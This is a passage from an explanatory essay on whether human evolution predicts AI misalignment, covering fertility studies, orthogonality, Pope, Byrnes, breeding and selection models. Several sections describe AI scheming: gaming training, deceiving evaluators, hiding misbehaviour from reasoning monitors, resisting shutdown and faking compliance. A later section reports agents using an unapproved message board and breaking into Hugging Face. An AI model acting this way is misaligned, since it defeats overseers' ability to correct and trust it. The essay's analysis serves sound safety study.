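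These genetic studies test intelligence only indirectly. The Icelandic score combined genetic variants associated with years of schooling, which also depends on patience, health and ambition, and it explained less than 4 percent of the differences in schooling. When Kong and colleagues analyzed schooling and the score together, Icelandic men had slightly more children for each extra year of schooling, but fewer children the higher their score.

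### Why the sign changes

Studies disagree partly because they count different people. Early researchers often tested schoolchildren and compared their scores with how many siblings they had. This method leaves out adults without children, and low-scoring adults are more often childless. In 1962, a team led by James Higgins instead compared people's own scores with how many children they had, including people who had none, and the apparent link between low intelligence and large families almost disappeared. Surveys can go wrong in a similar way by missing people with very low scores.

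Other differences are probably real. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui explain them with a model in which a person gets satisfaction from income and from children:

U = u(Y) + aN, where Y = (1 − bN)W

N is the number of children, and a is how strongly the person wants them. W is what the person could earn working full time, b is the share of working time that each child takes up, and Y is the income left. Higher potential earnings make each child more expensive, because an hour with the child costs more in lost pay, and this leads people to have fewer children (the substitution effect). Higher earnings also make people richer, so they mind the lost pay less, and this leads them to have more (the income effect).

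Suppose two people each choose to have two children, and each child takes a fifth of the parent's working time. For one person, extra money loses value slowly as income grows (u′ = Y^(−1/2)), and for the other it loses value quickly (u′ = Y^(−2)). If potential earnings rise by 20 percent for both, and each wants children as much as before, the best number of children falls to 1.4 for the first person and rises to about 2.3 for the second.

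If intelligence raises earnings, it can therefore change family size in either direction. Children usually take more time from women, who do most of the childcare in most countries, and this may be why the negative results are more common among women. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reports that education is correlated with family size in opposite directions for men and women, and lists similar findings from several Nordic countries. The economic model also predicts stronger selection against these genetic scores among people who are poor, unmarried or less educated. Hugh-Jones and Edwards found this in the United States among poor and unmarried people, but not among less educated people.

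Attitudes may have changed as well. Kolk and Barclay suggest that educated, high-status people adopted the ideal of a small family first, so more intelligent people tended to have fewer children for much of the twentieth century. Once the ideal had spread to everyone, the people with the most money and the best chance of finding a partner were the ones who could have the two or three children most people wanted.

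All this makes the number of children a poor measure of values. People may have more or fewer children than they wanted. In Kanazawa's own results, for example, the more intelligent young men said more often that they wanted no children, but they were no more likely to end up without any.

### Intelligence and character

A more direct approach is to compare the characters of more and less intelligent people. In 2023 Kevin Stanek and Deniz Ones combined about a century of research on personality and mental ability, covering millions of people. The best-known link is with openness, which includes curiosity and an interest in ideas. They also found that people with higher ability tended to be somewhat more industrious and compassionate, and less prone to depression and bad temper. Most of the correlations were modest. Some of the link with openness arises because questionnaires measure openness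 partly by whether people say they enjoy difficult ideas.

Criminals have lower test scores than other people on average. Kanazawa explains this by his theory of novelty, since theft and violence are old ways of competing while police and courts are new. Simpler explanations are that clever offenders may escape conviction more often, and that people with good jobs have more to lose by going to prison. A clean record also doesn't necessarily show better character, since some people who never need to steal would do so if they were poor.

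In a series of experiments published in 2019, Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos gave participants a test of pattern puzzles and, without telling them, put higher and lower scorers in separate groups. Participants then played a repeated *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each of two players gains by cheating in any single round, though both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. After each round, there was a fixed chance that the game would continue with the same partner. The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups cooperated about equally often at first. Cooperation then rose in the higher-scoring groups until it was nearly universal, and fell in the lower-scoring ones.

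When the experimenters made each game likely to end sooner, the difference disappeared. The high-scoring players had evidently understood that cheating a partner now would leave them worse off later, and they cooperated less when they had less to lose. Participants who scored high on agreeableness, a trait closer to kindness, also cooperated more, but only for a while. The experiments are good evidence that intelligent people are better at finding arrangements that benefit everyone, including themselves, but they provide little evidence about how the same people would treat someone who could not retaliate.

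More intelligent people thus tend to behave somewhat better, but much of the difference could come from having better ways to achieve ordinary goals. This is compatible with Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which allows intelligence and goals to be related among actual people. A brilliant and cruel person is an example of what the thesis allows, though only within the human range of intelligence.

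### A narrow range of minds

A skeptic of the thesis might reply that the weak link between intelligence and kindness is misleading, because all humans are of roughly similar intelligence compared with the minds that could exist. This objection is based on *range restriction*, the distortion of a correlation when the sample covers only a small part of the possible variation. For example, height matters a great deal in basketball, but it predicts success much less well among professional players because nearly all of them are tall.

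Suppose that intelligence and kindness correlate at 0.5 across all possible minds, and measure both on scales with a standard deviation of 1. Kindness then equals half of a mind's intelligence plus other influences, which have a variance of 0.75. Now take a sample whose spread in intelligence is a fifth of the full one, a standard deviation of 0.2. Intelligence contributes only 0.5² × 0.2² = 0.01 to the variance of kindness in this sample, while the other influences still contribute 0.75. The correlation is

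r = √(0.01 / 0.76) ≈ 0.11

or, for any true correlation ρ and any share u of the full spread,

r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

An extra point of intelligence brings as much extra kindness in the sample as elsewhere. The effect is harder to notice there because other influences account for almost all the differences in kindness.

Psychologists can reverse this calculation when they know the full spread. For example, a university that admits only applicants with high test scores can use every applicant's score to estimate how well the test would have predicted grades if it had admitted everyone. Nobody knows the full spread for all possible minds, so the table shows what an observed correlation of 0.11 would imply under different guesses about it.

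| Share of the full spread that humans cover | Implied correlation across all minds |
|---|---|
| One half | 0.23 |
| One fifth | 0.50 |
| One tenth | 0.76 |
| One fiftieth | 0.99 |

Assuming that humans cover a small enough share of the full spread turns any positive correlation into near certainty that superintelligent minds are kind. The same method also inflates negative correlations. An observed correlation of −0.05, which could easily arise by chance or from a badly worded questionnaire, becomes −0.93 if humans cover a fiftieth of the full spread.

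Knowing the full range would not be enough to make the calculation reliable, because the correction also assumes that intelligence and kindness are related in the same way outside the sample as inside it. Everyone in these studies has a human brain, with whatever inborn social feelings that includes, and almost all grew up among people who cared for them. Like twin studies, these studies cannot detect the effect of a condition that everyone shares. If every flowerpot in an experiment contains a seed, the measurements may show that plants grow taller with more water, but not that a pot without a seed grows nothing. Similarly, intelligence may make people more considerate only because they already care about others to some degree.

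Humans and AIs also have different incentives. A clever person can usually do well by keeping promises and staying out of prison, since other people are about as strong and can punish cheating. An AI that could copy itself, or that no longer needed human cooperation, would not have the same reasons to behave well. Because the million or more conscripts in Sweden and Norway are all human, they are closer to one case than to a million as evidence about other kinds of minds. For the same reason, a weak correlation between intelligence and goals among humans is not evidence for the orthogonality thesis, since it does not show that the two are independent in other kinds of minds.

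### Goals that broaden with intelligence

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, draws a different lesson from human interests. Its author accepts that intelligence does not make a mind moral and that very strange minds could exist. The essay argues against the further claim that an AI which reflects on itself and keeps improving would stay attached to a trivial goal left over from its training. The standard example is an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

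Much of the argument is about competition. An AI devoted to paperclips would have to keep its concept of a paperclip intact while its understanding of physics changed completely. It would also have to keep paperclips as its final aim after learning that the aim was an accident of training, and resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. It might face rivals that pursued intelligence and power for their own sake and had none of these constraints. Following the philosopher Nick Land, the author expects minds whose goal is greater intelligence to win.

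The author calls humans weak evidence for the essay's claim, "When cognition scales, goals generalize." People still have the appetites of other mammals, as seen in dinner, flirting and Las Vegas. But they have also built the Large Hadron Collider, and nobody who saw it would guess that its builders evolved to store calories and impress mates. A common reply is that such projects are the old drive for status in a new setting, like an oversized peacock's tail. The author accepts this description but thinks it supports the claim. An urge to explore the next valley became a wish to map the radiation left over from the Big Bang, and a wish for status somehow led to abstract mathematics and Antarctic expeditions.

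The examples are real, but it is less clear that intelligence broadened the goals. People mostly added new interests to their old ones rather than replacing them, and a physicist who studies the early universe still likes sugar. Another of the essay's examples is people who ruin their lives over chess, which is a very narrow goal. Culture was also responsible for much of the change, since people with the same brains lived for tens of thousands of years without abstract mathematics. If goals do broaden with intelligence, more intelligent people should have broader goals than others. The link between ability and openness mildly supports this, but a person can be curious about many things and still want the same few things as everyone else.

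The claim about competition also faces objections. The essay discusses one, that an AI could pursue knowledge and power for the sake of paperclips and so behave just like a rival that wanted them for their own sake. The author replies that the important question is which motives last through a long period of change, but gives no evidence that motives that serve another goal last less well. A commenter points out that ants are enormously successful without being clever, and that vast numbers of simple, fast-changing programs might outcompete a few brilliant ones. The author answers that ants are not competing with humans for control of the future, and that humans could change the ants' surroundings faster than the ants could adapt. The genetic results from Iceland, Britain and the United States are a further problem, because intelligence may be useful in almost every setting, as the author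 says, and still be associated with having fewer descendants for generations at a time.

The author regards lock-in as the main difficulty. An AI with a foolish goal, such as making paperclips, might not need to keep winning if it could defeat all its rivals once and then prevent new ones from appearing. The author replies that holding such a position forever would take great intelligence, because the AI would have to repair itself, control its own copies and prepare for unknown threats. But this only gives the AI a reason to stay intelligent, which it could do while still wanting paperclips.

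Even if the essay is right, it gives little reassurance to people worried about AI, because its author does not think peaceful coexistence with humans is likely. An AI trained to be helpful whose goals broadened into a love of physics would have departed from its training, just as one obsessed with paperclips would have. The essay agrees with the argument from evolution on this point and suggests that more intelligent minds would depart further from their training.

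The author names several findings that would count against the essay. One is that increasingly capable AI models keep to their exact training targets even as their understanding of the world changes. Another is that reflection does not usually unsettle narrow goals, in humans or in AIs. A commenter found the argument plausible but had trouble making it definite enough to bet on. The part about humans would be easier to test, by asking the same people about their aims repeatedly over many years and comparing the changes with their test scores. The British study that Kanazawa used has followed its members since 1958, but they were asked only once, at age 23, whether they intended to have children.

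## How AI training compares with evolution

The developers of an AI system choose what a training run rewards, watch the results and can stop the run. Nobody did this for human evolution. Defenders of the argument from evolution think the difference matters little, because in both cases a process that scores behaviour produces a mind whose desires nobody set directly. Critics think that animal breeding, or the learning within a single human life, is a closer match to AI training.

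| Process | What it adjusts | Signal | How often | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | How common gene variants are | Survival and reproduction | Once a generation | Nobody |
| Selective breeding | How common gene variants are | The breeder's choice of parents | Once a generation | The breeder |
| Learning within a life | Connections in one brain | Inborn rewards and errors of prediction | Constantly | Parents, teachers and the learner |
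| AI training | Weights of one network | A measured error or reward | After each batch of examples | The developers |

Natural selection and gradient descent also differ in how much information each correction carries. An animal's number of offspring is a single result for its whole genome and doesn't show which genes helped. Gradient descent makes a separate correction to every weight. A process that tried small random changes and kept the helpful ones would move in the same direction as gradient descent on average, but much more slowly. In a network with a billion weights, a random step, taken in the better of its two directions, typically reduces the error about one forty-thousandth as much as a gradient step of the same length. This difference in speed does not by itself show that the two processes lead to different wants.

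Byrnes thinks the usual comparison between AI training and evolution matches the wrong things. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he compares the human genome to the code that programmers write for a training run, a lifetime of learning to the run itself, and an adult to the trained network. Evolution then corresponds, at most, to an automated search over a few settings in the code.

### Pope's arithmetic

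Soares's prediction of a sharp left turn relies on how quickly human abilities surpassed those of other animals. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope, one of the originators of shard theory, attributes this speed to a peculiarity of evolution: animals learn throughout their lives, but what they learn is lost when they die, and only slow genetic change passes to the next generation. Humans began to pass on their knowledge through culture, so each generation could start from what the last one had learned.

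Pope estimates the effect by assuming that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.2 billion updates

Genetic selection makes one update in the same time. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn becomes a lasting part of culture, culture still gets about 120,000 updates, so it advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes.

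This result holds even if the assumptions are far off. If one genetic update were worth 1,000 brain updates, culture would still be about 120 times faster. The calculation is weaker in how it counts updates, because a brain update that improves someone's aim with a spear and a shift in gene frequencies across a species can't be measured in the same unit. The calculation makes it plausible that culture was much faster, but the figure of 100,000 has no precise meaning.

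Pope concludes that evolution had left an enormous reserve of learning unused, and that AI developers have no such reserve. They put most of their computing power into one large training run, rather than training millions of small networks, deleting each one and then slightly adjusting the design. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power, so even its preparatory work probably used less than the final run. Researchers have tried two-level training, but in one well-known method the inner level used only 10 to 40 times as much computing power as the outer level, and researchers later got about the same performance with almost no inner-level training.

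Pope says that to repeat what happened to humans, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose own training signal had nothing to do with human values, give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. He allows that AI abilities could still rise rapidly if AIs speed up AI research or collect their own new training data, but he expects either route to be less abrupt than the human case and easier to test in advance. A commenter under *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* suggests that somebody might also get language models to learn stably by themselves, and doubts that the resulting rise would be gradual.

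### Ancient and modern people as separate training runs

Pope also rejects the part of the argument that concerns values, because nobody alive today grew up in the ancestral environment. The argument treats that environment as training and the modern world as deployment, so that condoms and ice cream show how a trained system behaves in new conditions. But each brain starts learning at birth, from whatever rewards its surroundings provide. An ancient forager and a modern accountant are therefore two training runs that began from nearly the same design and used different data. The equivalent in AI would be to train two fresh copies of a network on different data and find that they behave differently, which would surprise nobody.

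This explains why someone who grew up with ice cream likes it, without assuming that an old preference generalized badly. It works less well for changes that people first encounter as adults. Many of the first women to take the contraceptive pill had grown up without it, but they still wanted it as adults. Pope could answer that the pill left their inborn rewards intact, and that their behavior conflicted only with fitness, which had never been a signal in anyone's brain.

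Pope thinks that learning within a lifetime is a much better guide to AI than evolution is, but this comparison also does not imply that a trained mind will want exactly what its training rewards. Byrnes notes that he does not want to take cocaine, although it would stimulate his brain's reward system far more strongly than most things he does want. People acquire their values through rewards and then often decline larger rewards that conflict with those values. Most people are glad of this, but a developer whose reward perfectly described the intended goal might not be, because the AI could still come to want something else.

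### How little anyone knows about the rise of culture

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, disputes the biology in Pope's account. Many animals pass on some of what they learn. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams. Monkeys have "mirror neurons", brain cells that respond both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another animal do the same, which should make imitation easy. If species could gain a huge amount by passing on more of what they learned, and some had the means, Kulveit finds it strange that none did so for so long.

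Kulveit suggests that something else may have been missing, such as symbolic language, easier cooperation, or fire, which saved energy on digestion. Another possibility is that ideas began to spread from brain to brain faster than people forgot them, which started a second process of evolution. He imagines a world in which anyone who repeats one particular string of 128 bits can cast a useful spell. Its inhabitants could be very good at copying one another and still make no progress until somebody stumbled on the string, after which progress would be sudden. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, a later essay on the dispute, takes from Kulveit the point that there is no consensus on which human innovation was decisive.

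The objection seriously weakens one of Pope's inferences. Pope argues that if people understand the mechanism behind the jump in human capability, and that mechanism is absent from AI development, then evolution is no evidence about AI. Kulveit denies that people understand it. But animals that imitate their parents mostly copy what to do without learning why it works, so human culture may still have been a new kind of channel. Kulveit's doubts also concern only the jump in capability, and modern people are separate training runs from ancient people regardless of how culture began.

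### A designer who leaves

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to support detailed predictions, and replaces the analogy with a story. A demigod called Ev designs human beings 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to have high inclusive fitness, given how everyone else behaves. She gives the brain a powerful learning system and inborn drives, such as disliking pain and liking sugar. She tests groups of these humans in Africa, adjusts the design until they do well, and leaves. In 2025 she comes back to see how they are doing.

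In Byrnes's analogy, Ev stands for the programmers of a future AI, and each human lifetime of learning stands for the AI's training. Byrnes thinks much of what people do would surprise her. Some people care intensely about the position of Jupiter. Others have altered the drives she gave them, using Ozempic for hunger or Adderall for attention. She gave people a taste for novelty so that they would explore their surroundings, and they use it to explore imaginary landscapes in video games while sitting indoors. He sees a pattern in which technology, over time, has let people satisfy their drives more directly while achieving less of what the drives were for.

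The story only partly avoids the problem of assigning a goal to evolution. Ev has a plan, but Byrnes points out that readers can give her any final goal that would have led her to design the same ancient humans. He therefore claims only that she would be surprised, and that AI programmers might be too.

Some of the surprise arises because Ev's humans die and their children learn everything afresh in a world that earlier generations have changed, which need not happen in AI training. Byrnes compares this whole succession of lives to one AI, or a group of AIs, working unsupervised, so Pope's objection about separate training runs still has some force. Byrnes would answer that adults never stop learning, and that one person's goals can change greatly over several decades.

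Byrnes gives a more general reason why an AI might change its world as much as humans did. Scientific progress requires people to generate ideas, select the good ones and build on them. Pope focuses on passing ideas from one mind to another, which language models do easily. Byrnes thinks the greater change will come when AIs can also judge for themselves which ideas make sense, and retain what they learn. They would then face options that nobody had considered during their training. He adds that humans did not change their world in a single leap, since Ev would be even more astonished if she returned after another 100,000 years.

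Unlike Ev, programmers can test an AI in a closed environment, examine its internal workings and supervise it while it runs. Byrnes has limited faith in testing beforehand, because he knows how people behave and is still radically uncertain about what humanity will do in the future. He takes supervision more seriously and concedes that it makes a big difference, since Ev was away on Mount Olympus for the whole 100,000 years. Most of the danger in the story comes from her absence, so the story is a good warning about an AI that works alone for years but a poor one about an AI whose developers check and correct it every day.

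A commenter on *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* argues that evolution's specification for humans was very crude, consisting of a few desires for food and comfort, while developers give AIs an enormous record of human thought and written rules of conduct, and that the resulting models understand people well. Byrnes replied in early 2025 that the change he fears had not yet begun, so the good behaviour of existing models could not settle the matter.

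### Long tasks, memory and groups of agents

When Pope wrote, people mostly used language models to answer one question at a time. By late 2026 developers were training models by reinforcement learning on long tasks, giving them ways to keep notes, and running them in large teams. These changes give an inner process more room between corrections. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* calls this room "optimization slack" and suggests using it to measure how well the comparison with evolution fits.

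Suppose an agent produces 50 words or parts of words a second and works for a day before anything grades the result. It takes about 4.3 million steps without correction, about 280 times fewer than the 1.2 billion in Pope's human generation. A team of agents can take far more. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that it ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents solved it in 88 hours, which at the same assumed speed would be about 160 billion steps, more than a hundred times Pope's figure. These steps are no more comparable to brain updates than brain updates are to genetic ones, but a large gap between the two levels is no longer far-fetched.

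To solve a problem of this kind, agents have to meet Byrnes's three requirements by generating ideas, rejecting bad ones and building on good ones. This is easier in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof. Byrnes expects the larger change when AIs can do the same in fields such as law or philosophy, where there is no such check.

Pope's other conditions fit AI training less well. A baby's brain has to learn almost everything it will know about human values, but an agent starts each task with what its network has already absorbed from human writing, including a detailed idea of what people care about. Developers can also score both an agent's reasoning and its results, whereas natural selection never had access to an animal's thoughts. However, Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which strong penalties for misbehaviour visible in a model's reasoning led the model to hide the misbehaviour.

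The closest thing AI has to culture is groups of agents that learn from one another. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found, in an investigation published in August, that the agents were supposed to be isolated but had communicated on an unapproved message board. One agent's discoveries could therefore reach the others without changing the network's weights, much as a new tool can spread through a tribe without changing its genes. However, OpenAI can delete a message board if it knows the board exists, whereas nobody could delete human culture, which lasted for thousands of generations.

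The two-level picture thus fits AI better in 2026 than it did in 2023, because more now happens between corrections, but it still fits badly on who can intervene. This may not bring the two sides closer to agreement. A commenter under *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* remarks that people who share Pope's view would concede if they saw a lot of slack, while people who share Yudkowsky's would not be reassured by seeing little. People in the second group also worry about whether anyone will use the chance to intervene, and do it well.

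### Breeding as a closer comparison

Like an AI developer, a breeder has a purpose and can change the rules of selection. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from fur farms in Siberia, selecting those that reacted most calmly to people. His colleague Lyudmila Trut reported in 1999 that the tamest class, pups that whined for attention and licked their handlers, made up 18 percent of the tenth generation and 35 percent of the twentieth. Some of the foxes also had floppy ears, curly tails or patches of white fur. Nobody had selected for these traits, although the fur farms may already have had foxes with some of them.

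Belyaev's foxes want to be near people, which is what he was after, though they know nothing of his selection criterion. A breeder can therefore succeed completely with an animal that has no interest in meeting the selection criterion, so it is less alarming than it sounds that people do not want fitness. Developers can likewise succeed with an AI that does not want a high training score, as long as its wants lead to the behaviour they hoped for, including in situations they did not test.

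Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI systems on human preferences, replied to Yudkowsky in 2022 by comparing AI training to selective breeding. He called natural selection a weak analogy because developers can shape training deliberately. He thought that humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite plausibly show both qualities across the full current range of human behaviour. If the cleverest of these friendly humans carefully continued the breeding programme, he expected it to fail only at abilities far beyond those of people today. He presented this conclusion as tentative, and it can't be firmer because nobody has bred an animal that could understand the breeding programme.

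Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that for most of history breeders worked without knowing how inheritance works, and that new potato varieties often turned out poisonous because a dormant gene had become active again. They compare these breeders to engineers who cannot read the networks they train. Breeders also select only on what they can observe in a test, so a fox that licks its keeper's hand may still kill the keeper's hens if nobody selected against that.

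### Selection that continues after people understand it

A fox being bred for tameness cannot fake it to be chosen as a parent, because it does not know what the test is for. People do understand natural selection, but only a few generations have, too few for selection to have changed people much in response. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what would happen if selection for fitness continued after people understood fitness. The question matters because an AI may come to understand its training while gradient descent is still changing the AI.

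The kinds of AI that Carlsmith describes in *Scheming AIs* (2023) suggest three possible results of selecting people for how many children they have. Selection might produce people who want descendants for their own sake. It might leave people with their old desires but make those desires lead to children more reliably, for instance by making contraception repulsive to them. Or it might favour people who care most about something else, such as music, and raise large families only so that music lovers will hold power later. Counting their children would not tell these groups apart. Carlsmith calls an AI of the last kind a "schemer". It tries to score well in training because it expects this to give it, or other AIs with similar goals, power later.

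In an example Carlsmith takes from Hubinger and colleagues, developers train a robot to go to place A, but it wants to go to place B. If it goes to B during training, the developers' updates will change it. It therefore goes to A until the updates stop, then goes to B for as long as it likes.

Carlsmith doubts that the schemer's original goal would survive intact. He imagines a trillionaire offering him billions to spend on good causes if he first stacks bricks in a desert for a million years. A machine connected to his brain would strengthen whatever made him stack well and weaken whatever made him stack badly. He could try to protect his values by always stacking as well as possible, so that the machine would have only his skill left to improve. But he suspects that he would come out loving well-laid bricks and revolted by crooked ones, because habits of attention and taste are part of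 both a person's skills and their values.

He credits Katja Grace with a further difficulty. If an AI would perform well in training whether it wanted to make paperclips or staples, then performing well does not keep it wanting paperclips. Its goal could drift to staples without any loss of reward. An AI that expected this would have less reason to scheme.

Training that continues after an AI understands the training process might correct the AI's goals, or it might teach the AI to hide them. Human evolution provides no evidence about which result to expect, because natural selection has had little time to act on humans since they came to understand it.

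### Whether natural selection acts on AI systems

The arguments above use evolution as a comparison, but Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, claims that AI systems are themselves subject to natural selection. His claim does not depend on whether gradient descent resembles evolution. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) relies on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems vary because companies and armies want different things from them. Later systems resemble earlier ones when developers copy or imitate the earlier systems or reuse their data, and some kinds spread faster because more users adopt them.

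Hendrycks expects the winning AIs to be selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whatever they intend. An agent told not to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught breaking it, so it will sometimes lose business to the other agent, and this will pressure its owner to relax the rule. Appearing useful can help a product spread as much as being useful does. AI generations might also take minutes, so much selection could happen within one human lifetime.

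Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's three conditions. Dogs such as cocker spaniels meet them too, since they vary, inherit their traits and differ in how many puppies they have. Yet selection has made many breeds obedient, because breeders kept aggressive dogs from reproducing. Hendrycks's prediction therefore also requires selection to be blind, as it is in the wild. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction. AI systems fit this definition, since people decide which ones to copy and release. They do not claim that domesticated systems are safe, because a breeder can select for viciousness and an army could do the same with weapons.

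Hendrycks had anticipated part of this, arguing that developers who select against selfishness may make their agents less competitive, and that other developers will then build the more selfish kind. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition made flying safer, because airlines with poor safety records lost passengers. Aviation is a favourable example, though, because the people who die in a crash are usually the airline's customers, and they choose the safer airline for their own sake. If an AI makes money for its owner by deceiving strangers, the owner has less reason to replace it, and Hendrycks's comparison with profitable companies that pollute fits that case better.

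A clever AI might also deceive the people who select it. Boudry and Friederich answer that it would need a selfish motive, and that the argument cannot assume the selfishness it is meant to explain. But deception can spread even if no AI starts with such a motive. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models AIs that design their own successors. If an AI's reproductive success is the sum of what it gains from being useful and what it gains from deceiving evaluators, selection increases both usefulness and deception. This result supports basing reproduction on objective tests of performance rather than on human judgement.

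In the same model, an AI's long-run success depends on how good its descendants are at designing further descendants, and only indirectly on how many copies it leaves. For example, a design with four successors that average one successor each has four descendants after two generations, while a design that averages 2.5 successors in both generations has more than six. Without further assumptions, fitness need not rise and may even fall towards zero.

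Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AIs "go feral", copying themselves without human control and competing for computing power and money, selection would favour those that resist being switched off.

### When selection favours helping people

Lo and Zhao's model, dated 18 November 2026, gives conditions under which selection would favour AIs that benefit humans. Each copy of an AI can either perform a service for people, which uses a fraction c of its resources, or put all its resources into making more copies. If helpful AIs only make humanity richer, selection does not favour them, because their selfish competitors share the benefit while putting all their resources into copying.

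Helpfulness can spread if people reward it selectively. AIs with the same weights and infrastructure can all fail at once. Suppose this happens with probability p in each cycle of training and deployment, and that people then restore a helpful copy with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s. Let h be the AIs' ability to restore themselves, as a fraction of people's ability to restore them. The share of helpful behaviour that grows fastest in the long run is

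f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2s − 1)

where s is above one half, and results below 0 or above 1 count as 0 or 1. The first term is the value of helpfulness as insurance. The second is what the AIs lose as an incentive when people restore selfish copies by mistake, and the third what they lose when they can recover without people.

If the chance of a failure is 2 percent and helping costs a tenth of an AI's resources, the formula gives these shares:

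| Chance that people restore a helpful copy (s) | AIs cannot restore themselves | AIs have a tenth of people's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% |

Even when people make no mistakes, only a fifth of behaviour is helpful, because failures are rare but helping always has a cost. Rewarding AIs in normal times works much better. Lo and Zhao show that selection favours complete helpfulness when (2s − 1)B is at least c, where B is that reward as a fraction of what an AI normally earns and c is the cost of helping. With s at 95 percent and the same cost as before, a reward of about 11 percent is enough.

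Boudry and Friederich's domesticated AIs correspond to a high s and an h of zero, while Hendrycks's AIs correspond to an s that is too low or an h that is rising. The model supports either prediction, depending on numbers that nobody has measured. It also gives two reasons to expect the favourable conditions to weaken. AIs may invest in restoring themselves, and people may not check which AIs deserve help, because checking takes effort and those who leave it to others still receive most of the benefit.

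Lo and Zhao find that when people judge AIs imperfectly, weak penalties fail to discourage selfish behaviour, while very strong ones can make evading control or faking compliance more rewarding than complying. Helpfulness that depends on restrictions fades after people lift them, unless some reward for it remains.

AIs may help people somewhat but still not enough for humans to survive. In the model, selfish AIs do more harm as they become more numerous relative to people. If these AIs need human help to recover from failures, a shrinking human population also weakens them, which limits the damage. If they can recover on their own, the human decline may reinforce itself, because fewer people can restore fewer AIs, so helping people benefits AIs even less.

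## How much one species can show about AI

Lo and Zhao's model of AI populations depends on numbers nobody has measured. Human evolution, by contrast, is a real case, but it is only one. Yudkowsky and Soares give it a great deal of weight, and some of their critics give it none.

### A sample of one

The human case is enough to refute the claim that selecting minds for some result always produces minds that want that result. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, which attacks nearly every other use of the comparison, accepts this one.

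One case is much weaker evidence about how often this happens. Suppose some fraction of outer processes produce minds that want something else, and every fraction from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at first. After a single case in which it happened, the best estimate of the fraction is two thirds, but the 95 percent range runs from 16 to 99 percent. Ten cases out of ten would raise the estimate to 92 percent and the bottom of the range to about 72 percent. Billions of people still count as one case because they all share one evolutionary history.

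Counting other animals would enlarge the sample. But a squirrel, which like a human does not want descendants above all else, has no concept of fitness and so cannot want it. That makes it poor evidence about minds that can understand fitness and could want it. The calculation also assumes that AI training belongs in the same group as evolution. Someone who grouped it with dog breeding or schooling would start from different cases and get a different estimate.

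### Standards chosen after the result

Careful experimenters decide what will count as success before they see the data. Nobody did this for human evolution, and people succeed by some standards and fail by others. Suppose there are five reasonable standards and humans had an independent 50 percent chance of meeting each. They would then have a 97 percent chance of meeting at least one, and the same chance of missing at least one. An advocate and a critic who each chose a standard afterwards could therefore almost always both find support. Real standards overlap, which lowers these figures but doesn't remove the problem.

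The usual examples have a similar weakness, because writers choose ice cream and condoms for being striking departures from fitness. They rarely mention the fear of heights, disgust at rotten meat or the difficulty of ignoring a crying baby, all of which still serve fitness fairly well. A fair count would list human wants before checking whether each one still serves fitness.

Cannell does name a result he would have counted as failure, an intelligent species dying out for lack of births, and he says there is no sign that this ever happened on Earth. But if humans had died out this way, they would not be here to look for signs of it.

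### What survivors can observe

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, study this problem as it affects a different argument, that engineers should be able to build human-level AI because blind evolution produced human intelligence. They compare the possibility that intelligence evolves on most planets with life to the possibility that it requires so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both cases, everyone who asks how likely intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it did. This is an *observation selection effect*, because anyone able to make the observation was certain to see the same thing.

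Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, each person should reason as if drawn at random from all the observers in some chosen group. The *self-indication assumption* adds that a person's own existence favours hypotheses on which many observers exist. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. With self-sampling alone, the chance of heads is 100/101, because everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only 1 percent would after tails. With self-indication added, the chance is one half, because ten people are in those rooms either way.

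Under self-sampling, the existence of human intelligence is no evidence about how hard it was to evolve. But under self-indication, someone who began by thinking the easy and hard scenarios equally likely would come to think the easy one 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely.

Cannell concedes in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that we would not exist if this kind of failure had been too common while brains were evolving. But he thinks we could have found evidence of it in other species, such as traces of intelligent dinosaurs that suddenly vanished or the ruins of elephant cities. He counts the lack of such evidence as a sign that intelligence does not usually lead a species to abandon reproduction.

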